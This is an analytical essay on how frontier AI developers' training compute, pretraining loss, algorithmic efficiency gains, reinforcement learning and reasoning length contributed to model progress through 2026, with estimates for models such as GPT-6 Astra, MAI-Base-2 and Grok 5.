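OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. According to Epoch AI, new methods for training reasoning models let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount as before on post-training. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and depends on the test.

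OpenAI could have used the same methods on a base model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, post-training data and time. It also had too few spare chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He said such a run would have tied up about half the company's GPUs for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

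During these years, some models improved considerably without a larger pretraining run. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

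When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, credited its improvement to both better pretraining and better post-training. He said that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and that there were no walls in sight. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 points on its Capabilities Index, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Vinyals's remark is good evidence that pretraining could still improve, though he was promoting his own team's model. It doesn't show whether the improvement came from a larger run. Google trained the model on its own TPUs but hasn't said how many it used or for how long.

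### OpenAI's loss figures and GPT-6

In November 2026, OpenAI published the first long series of loss figures from a leading developer. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki released the figures hoping that developers would agree to report the loss and use it in shared safety standards.

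overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.70.

The loss has fallen very unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the three years before.

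*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the series as confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining still works. That reading is correct, though limited, and it is hard to reconcile with the predictions of a wall made in 2024. But Raschka also says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI's chart uses dates instead, so it can't show how much of the fall came from bigger runs.

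The measurement may also be unreliable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so changing their length can alter the loss per token even if the model is equally good. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, which could make the flat years look flatter than they were. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

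If the acceleration is real, it may be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) notes that the bend in the curve coincides with Spud, the base model that OpenAI finished in about March 2026. Greg Brockman had described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and had a backlog of ideas and chips to use, so it could complete several larger runs within five or six months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the leading hypothesis. If it is right, the loss will fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

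Some of the chips were at new sites. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, opened in phases from 2025, and Epoch AI cited it that September as one reason to expect a larger training run for GPT-6. Brockman's remark about more than 100,000 GPUs suggests the forecast was right, though OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's total compute.

The gains over earlier models were large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, but both tests are now saturated. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that still has some room for improvement, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so the result of its largest known run doesn't isolate the effect of size.

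Neither Epoch AI's general index of ability nor METR's own shows a break at the same time as the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note. METR suggests a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and improving this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly moves. If so, reinforcement learning raised the scores during the years when the loss was flat, and pretraining accounted for some of the gains in 2026.

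### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

Anthropic discloses even less about its training runs. Mythos is a line of models above Opus, previously the company's largest, and Fable is the strongest line it sells to the public. Anthropic has given no chip count, training time or compute figure for Mythos or Fable.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, answered Pachocki with his own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Like OpenAI's loss, Anthropic's seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less marked. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies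 used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on measures such as Epoch AI's index but almost no change in loss. He warns that loss misses much of what makes models capable, a warning made somewhat more credible by the fact that his 2020 paper measured progress by loss.

A plot of capability scores for Anthropic's models, some of them unnamed, gives one indirect sign of what the larger Mythos models gained. METR published the plot, and dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and argued that the scores jumped with the first Mythos model and then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before. One would expect a jump from a step up in size, and the faster rise could come from Anthropic using the model in its own research. In its assessment, METR rejected the idea of a jump alone, but dprkay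 finds that a jump plus a steeper slope fits quite well. The argument depends on a guess about which unnamed model was Mythos, so it is suggestive at best.

### MAI-Base-2

The best-documented recent run is also one of the smaller ones. In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters in total and about 80 billion active. The model trained on about 50 trillion tokens, which gives:

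6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The run took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at peak speed the chips could have done 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The 6ND figure is 18% of this, well below the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. A low figure isn't surprising, because the 6ND rule omits some of the arithmetic and mixture-of-experts models make chips spend more time exchanging data. But the gap means that estimating a run's compute from its chip count and a standard utilisation can overstate it by a factor of two.

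MAI-Base-1 took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 8,192 GB200s. Its successor, MAI-Base-2, used about 3.8 times as much compute on twice as many chips. At MAI-Base-2's speed per chip, the MAI-Base-1 run would have taken about 20 days. Microsoft AI then trained MAI-Base-1 on another 3.55 trillion tokens in longer passages, which adds 12% to its total. It used only 4,096 chips for the final stage, so the chip count can change within a single run.

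If the corrected Chinchilla formula applied to these models, MAI-Base-2 would have about a fifth less reducible loss than MAI-Base-1. Microsoft's gain in practice is hard to judge because the available results compare MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models, not with MAI-Base-1. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff that MAI-Base-2 outperformed OpenAI's Spud with a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. He later made a more modest claim, announcing a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, "in the same ballpark" as Spud, according to Faisal's *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (2026).

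Suleyman's ratio implies that Spud took about 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft has private technical information about OpenAI's models, so he may well know, but he had an obvious reason to make his own team look efficient. If he is right, Spud used about half the compute usually attributed to GPT-4.5 and a fifth of Grok 4's. At MAI-Base-2's speed per chip, 27,000 GB200s could have trained it in 90 days. The fall in OpenAI's loss would then have begun with a run that needed far fewer than 100,000 chips.

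### How sites compare with runs

Sites have grown much faster than most of these runs. Epoch AI put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, at about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in late November 2026, up from 1.1 million in August. The number of physical chips is far lower. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 670,000 accelerators on the Memphis campus in September. According to *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026), Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts, and Musk says it will roughly double in about 30 days.

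If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nine times the estimated training compute for Grok 4 and 190 times the compute used for MAI-Base-2. MAI-Base-2 was trained on 16,000 chips, equal to less than 3% of Colossus 2.

Nobody uses the whole site that way. SpaceXAI, which built the largest known sites for training, shares this one with Anthropic, Cursor and now Reflection, another AI developer. Its agreement with Anthropic, one of its strongest competitors, covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article that cites SpaceX's filings with the US securities regulator. SpaceX also rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it did so after running into delays and mismatched chips when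 it tried to link the site to its other data centres.

A developer also has to divide its own chips between uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
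| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

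Two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public show a similar pattern. Final runs took 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, though MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Denain and Wu had expected companies that follow the leaders to need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. Only MiniMax fits that expectation. All three percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

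If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, and R&D took half of OpenAI's total, final runs would have used the equivalent of about 87,000 H100s working all year, based on the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A single 90-day run could use the equivalent of about 350,000 H100s if it were the only final run that year. These estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude because they combine a share from 2024 with a fleet from 2025.

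The size of the largest run is therefore partly a choice. A company could make one run several times larger without buying more chips by taking compute from users or experiments, but it would lose revenue or have less evidence that the run would work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told a podcast that developers want to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before they commit to a large run. So the small share of compute used for final runs doesn't show that developers have stopped believing larger runs produce better models.

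### Two delayed runs

Musk has announced the largest models. In November 2025 he said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model on which Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based. In April 2026 he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5.

It is hard to estimate the size of the runs from these numbers, because SpaceXAI hasn't published the number of active parameters or training tokens. If the 10-trillion-parameter model used about 3% of its parameters for each token, as MAI-Base-2 does, and also trained on 50 trillion tokens, its training would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Training on many more tokens could take far more compute. If seven models were training at once, none of them used the whole site.

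Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. It still hadn't appeared in early December, when several versions of Grok 4.8 were in testing. 新智元 reports that his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting from scratch the software for training, reinforcement learning and running models, using the programming languages C and C++. Engineers who had worked on software for SpaceX's Starship rocket took part. In November Musk conceded Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5 but said Grok 5 should beat Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months.

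The delay shows that owning the chips isn't enough to produce a leading model on time. Nobody outside the company has seen a larger model, so the delay isn't evidence that one would disappoint. 新智元 rightly points out that one model's success or failure couldn't prove or refute a scaling law. Grok 5 will have new data and software as well as a new size. If Musk's plan holds, the data will include everything that SpaceX has recorded in 25 years.

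Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run for a different reason, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the run would start at least six weeks late, in January 2027. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic expects less from a larger model, and if anything, delaying the run for safety is a sign that the company expects it to work.

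Such delays could become more common. Pachocki has proposed that each developer set limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when it can monitor and understand its models well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that developers could use the wait to find better training methods. If developers adopt such limits, the time between very large runs will no longer indicate what is technically possible.

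### Runs on more than 100,000 chips

GPT-6 Astra is the only named model whose developer has plainly said that a single training run used more than 100,000 chips. Brockman's remark doesn't include the chip type, the run's duration or the share spent on pretraining. If the chips were GB200s and ran for 90 days, the total would be about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP at MAI-Base-2's speed per chip, or 7.8 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation. Both figures are in the same range as Grok 4's total.

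Grok 4 is the other candidate, because Colossus has 200,000 GPUs. But xAI was describing the cluster it used for reinforcement learning, in which many chips can generate answers separately while others update the model, so the cluster's size doesn't show how many chips had to work in sync. Grok 3's pretraining used close to 100,000 GPUs, and the public figures don't show whether it used more or fewer than that.

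The evidence therefore supports runs of several times 10^26 FLOP on roughly 100,000 chips, but there is almost none about larger runs. You predicted in 2025 that nobody would pretrain a model with 10^27 FLOP until 2027, and no developer has yet announced one. A 90-day run on a million H100s would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run on a million newer chips would use more. No developer has published its utilisation for a run above 100,000 chips, or a forecast of the loss alongside the result. Nor has anyone released two models at this scale that differ only in the size of their pretraining run, which would show how much the extra chips improved the model.

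## Whether gains come from more compute or better methods

Each new model usually differs from the last in compute, training data, design and post-training at once, so outsiders have to estimate indirectly how much the extra chips contributed. This works fairly well for pretraining, because researchers can calculate how much extra compute would reduce the loss by as much as a better method does. It works much less well for reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which can raise test scores while hardly changing the loss.

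### The compute multiplier

A compute multiplier measures a better method by the compute it saves:

M = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, at equal loss

To measure how much compute a new method saves, a developer uses it to train several models of different sizes and fits a curve of loss against compute. The curve shows how much compute the new method needs to match the old model's loss.

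In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, compared its latest method with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. DeepSeek trained that model, which has 48.9 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. The losses below are in bits per byte of text, which allows a fair comparison between models that use different tokens.

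| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on research papers | Loss on private code | Loss on mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, small | 1.12 × 10^22 | 0.463 | 0.222 | 0.770 |
| Magic, medium | 1.58 × 10^23 | 0.407 | 0.202 | 0.647 |
| Magic, large | 1.63 × 10^24 | 0.383 | 0.194 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10^24 | 0.404 | 0.202 | 0.678 |

On research papers, DeepSeek's loss of 0.404 is an eighth of the way from the loss of Magic's medium model to that of its large one. If compute is interpolated on a logarithmic scale, Magic's method would need 1.34 times the medium model's compute, or about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to match DeepSeek. DeepSeek used 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP, about 46 times as much. Magic's own fitted curve gives a multiplier of 45.

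With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a multiplier of 50 would halve the reducible loss of a run of any size, as 50 times the compute would. A multiplier of 2.5 would cut it by 15%. But multipliers are less precise than they look, because loss curves are so flat at this scale. On code, the loss of Magic's large model was only 0.008 lower than that of its medium model, so a measurement error of 0.001 changes the multiplier by about a third.

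### The 2026 measurements

| New method | Compared with | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Magic, September 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 on code, 45 on papers, 127 on mathematical reasoning |
| Magic, September 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 47 on code, 35 on papers, 15 on mathematical reasoning |
| Magic, September 2026 | Kimi K2 | 31 on code, 41 on papers, 58 on mathematical reasoning |
| MAI-Base-2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.2 to 12.3 |
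| MAI-Base-2 | MAI-Base-1 | 6.3 to 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K2 | About 2.5 |

Magic says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It credits tens of separate changes to the model's design, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), the training objective and the choice of data. Magic removed text that overlapped with its tests from its own training data. It couldn't do this for its rivals' data, so any leaked test material would have helped the rivals. Another company, Fireworks, checked the losses of the rival models.

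The multiplier still varies widely with the type of text. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was 120 on computer science papers but only 21 on mathematics papers. Magic chooses its training data to build models for coding and AI research, so some of its advantage on those subjects probably comes from training on more text about them.

Another part of the gap may come from DeepSeek's decision to train a fairly small model on a lot of data, almost 700 tokens per active parameter, which makes the model cheaper to run. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer who cared only about loss could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. This estimate is rough because the formula describes models that use every parameter for every token.

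Microsoft's gains are smaller. According to Le Monde Informatique, the company found that MAI-Base-2 needs up to 12.3 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro for comparable results, depending on the test. Its engineers switched to an optimizer called Muon and used a mixture of experts in every layer. They also raised the utilisation of those layers from 24% to 35%, which lets the same chips do nearly 50% more arithmetic in the same time. This doesn't affect the 12.3 figure, which is based on operations rather than chip-hours.

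Magic and Microsoft both compared themselves with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Magic's multipliers are about ten times as large as Microsoft's. Magic may have found methods that Microsoft lacks, or the difference may come mostly from the text used for testing. Outsiders can't tell which, because Magic hasn't published the size of its models or the details of its changes.

Microsoft's comparison of its own two models separates the effects of compute and methods unusually clearly. MAI-Base-2 used about 3.8 times the compute of MAI-Base-1, and its better methods made that compute 6.3 to 12.7 times as effective. It should therefore match a run that used the old methods and 24 to 48 times the compute of MAI-Base-1. On a logarithmic scale, better methods supplied 58–66% of that gain and extra compute supplied the rest. The two also worked together, since Microsoft used some of the compute saved by better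 methods to train a larger model instead of reducing the compute it used.

Kimi (2026) presents Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi's model card reports a gain of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2 and attributes it to a new design, including a sparser mixture of experts that uses 16 of 896 experts at a time. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* adds that the figure also includes improved training and data recipes. If the figure is right, Magic's lead over Moonshot's best method is about 12 to 23 times, well below the 31 to 58 times Magic reports against K2.

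### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. The gain from Kimi K2 to K3, released a year apart, is close to that.

Magic has improved far faster. Its efficiency rose 505-fold between late 2024 and September 2026, including a 24-fold rise in about the last two months. Some of this was catching up, since its late-2024 method was 5.6 times less efficient than DeepSeek V4 Pro's. A company that starts behind can adopt ideas that others have published, so its rate of improvement is a poor measure of how fast the best methods are improving. Pretraining methods may also improve faster at OpenAI, which says an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements"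 could conceivably come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

It matters whether these methods help more in large runs than in small ones. If a method only lowers the constant in front of the power law, its multiplier is the same at every size. If it also makes the curve steeper, the multiplier grows with size. For example, raising the exponent of the reducible loss from 0.178 to 0.200 would increase the multiplier by about a third with each tenfold increase in compute.

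Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide the best historical evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but when they tested the main innovations on small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could account for came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Most of the other innovations they tested showed little such growth.

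Magic's figures show a hint of the same pattern. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, used about a quarter of V4 Pro's training compute. Magic's multiplier is higher against V4 Pro than against V4 Flash on all three kinds of text, rising from 29 to 48 on code, from 24 to 45 on papers and from 72 to 127 on mathematical reasoning. One would expect this if Magic's loss curve were steeper than DeepSeek's, but two DeepSeek models are too few to establish a slope.

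*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) compared two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on a test of knowledge. Among models that use all their parameters for every token, a tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 7.6 percentage points in Qwen3 and 14.8 points in Qwen3.5. The paper suggests that better data and pretraining methods explain much of the difference, but post-training may also have contributed.

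It also reports signs of diminishing returns among the largest models. The score rose only from 38.9% to 43.0% between mixture-of-experts models with 122 billion and 397 billion parameters, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in total parameters. But the active parameters grew only from 10 billion to 17 billion. The gain is about 18 points per tenfold increase in active parameters, and on that measure the slowdown disappears.

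Magic found that many changes that help tiny models don't help big ones. It therefore tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change only if a curve fitted to the results suggests it will help at full scale. Every few weeks it also trains a model at a tenth of full scale. Developers need a lot of compute to find out which methods work, so a larger cluster can improve a model even if the final run uses only a small part of the cluster.

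Magic's three models also show how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same, a comparison that is rare in public data. Going from the medium model to the large one reduced the loss 40–49% as much as going from small to medium, depending on the text. The corrected Chinchilla exponent implies about 56%. Three models are too few to tell whether returns are diminishing faster than Chinchilla's constants imply or Magic's curve is steeper and therefore closer to its floor.

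### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts at a problem more likely, so the model learns most from problems that it solves some of the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of its outcomes is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Progress therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It is slow while successes are rare, then fast, then slow again once the model solves nearly all the problems within its reach.

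Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, turned this into a formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the model's success rate before reinforcement learning, C is the reinforcement learning compute and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 20% of the possible gain at a quarter of C_mid, 33% at half, 50% at C_mid, 67% at twice C_mid and 80% at four times. Each doubling in this range adds 13% to 17% of the possible gain, so this part of the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis. OpenAI's chart for o1, on which the score rises by equal amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, may therefore show the middle of an S-curve.

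Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In their main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted a curve to the first 50,000 and used it to predict the rest. The model's success rate on held-out mathematics problems closely followed the prediction. The fitted curve had a ceiling of about 61%.

This was a much easier test than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, because it extended the curve by a factor of only two instead of 10,000. The run was also small by industry standards, using less than 1% of the chip-hours that Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Base-2. The ceiling also depends on the method. Some choices, such as the order in which the model sees the problems, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling, while others moved the ceiling itself. For example, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers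 raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer whose scores level off may therefore need a better method rather than more chips.

A larger pretrained model can also raise the ceiling on performance from reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to a much larger mixture-of-experts model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. One likely reason is that a better pretrained model succeeds more often at the start. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6% chance of producing a success to learn from in a batch of 64 attempts, compared with 47% for a model that solves it once in 100.

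In 2026, Magic compared two models that it had pretrained with the same recipe, the large one with about ten times the compute of the medium one. The large model's loss on mathematical reasoning was only 0.06 bits per byte lower. After a short period of reinforcement learning on mathematics, however, the large model solved 72% of a private set of 400 competition problems, and the medium model solved 31%. This is some of the best public evidence that a modest fall in loss can lead to a large gain in ability after post-training.

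Magic's chart doesn't show that the larger model gains more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. It plots reinforcement learning compute as a share of each model's pretraining compute, so at any point the large model has had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the medium one. The large model may also have been better at these problems before this training. A fair test would give both models the same amount of reinforcement learning compute and report how well each performed beforehand.

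### Longer reasoning

Ord attributes most of the recent gains to reinforcement learning teaching models to reason for longer, rather than to think better per token. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he calculated from OpenAI's charts that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much reasoning, but about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If Ord is right, much of the recent progress comes from the chips that run models for users, and models will become more expensive to use as this progress continues.

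According to OpenAI, writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower the loss, so the loss can't show whether gains come from more compute or better methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but that developers increased reasoning length, reinforcement learning and test-time compute within the same few months. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. This fits Ord's view, because the test gives a model less opportunity to turn extra compute into a better score. Another explanation, suggested by Epoch AI, is that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind.

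Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that rising costs explain most of the progress. A commenter on the essay proposed testing this by comparing how fast the cost of running models doubles with how fast the length of the tasks they can do doubles. People also cost more for longer tasks, so a higher cost per task needn't mean that AI is becoming less affordable. Suppose the length of feasible tasks doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. If the cost per task grows at the same rate, having AI do an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. If the cost per task instead doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year, and the same work costs twice as much.

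Some recent results don't fit Ord's account well. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in about half the time. Magic's large model passed 90% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for high-school students, with an average of just over 6,000 reasoning tokens per answer. By then, its reinforcement learning had used only about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. Neither case shows what caused the gain, but both show that a high score doesn't always require very long reasoning.

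The contributions of training and reasoning length may be impossible to separate exactly. A long chain of reasoning helps a model little without the right training, and a model with that training can't show its full ability in a short answer. Attributing the whole difference between short and long answers to reasoning length overstates its contribution, because the training made the long answers useful.

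### How much progress the loss misses

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. The study covered 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, then fitted a linear formula to predict the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the model's release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

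At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that improvement (plausible range 35–75%) came from something other than a lower loss. Better post-training and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates. The result changed little whether Ivanov measured the loss on web pages, code or other text. This weakens Ord's worry that measuring loss on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers train them on more code.

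The other half of the progress came with a lower loss, but larger runs don't account for all of that either. In Microsoft's case, extra compute supplied 34–42% of the pretraining gain. If that share held for open models in general, which nobody has shown, extra pretraining compute would have produced about a sixth to a fifth of their total progress. Ivanov doesn't know how well the result applies to the leading closed developers, where the share could be quite different.

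### When AI improves the methods

Faster research makes it harder to tell whether gains come from more compute or better methods. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal test scores and data on training compute, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included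 models from other developers, the ratio was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Compute could still have been contributing to progress, because the 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI assistance contributes 0.72, or 38% of the current pace. The remaining 1.18 includes whatever compute growth was already contributing before the acceleration. With the lower estimate of 1.4 for the new pace, AI assistance's share falls to 23%.

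Larger clusters can also lead to better methods, because a larger training run may produce a better AI research assistant, which then finds a way to make the next run more efficient. Measured as a compute multiplier, that gain would count as a better method, even though a cluster helped to produce it. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research is "compute *efficiency* gains rather than absolute compute". Running many copies of a research assistant and testing their ideas also takes compute that isn't counted in the final run.

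METR's data are also consistent with a direct effect of size, such as the jump that dprkay sees with the first Mythos model. Outsiders can't check how much size contributed, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

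## Whether there is enough training data

A larger cluster lowers the loss by as much as forecast only if its owner also has more text to train on. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, and people don't write usable new text nearly fast enough to keep up.

### How much text a larger run needs

Since model size and text should grow in about equal proportion, the best plan keeps the number of tokens per parameter roughly constant. Call that ratio τ. Then D = τN, and putting this into C = 6ND gives

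D = √(τC/6)

A run with a hundred times the compute therefore needs ten times the text. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens and a run of 10^28 FLOP needs 183 trillion. The corrected Chinchilla constants lower these figures to 50 trillion and 155 trillion.

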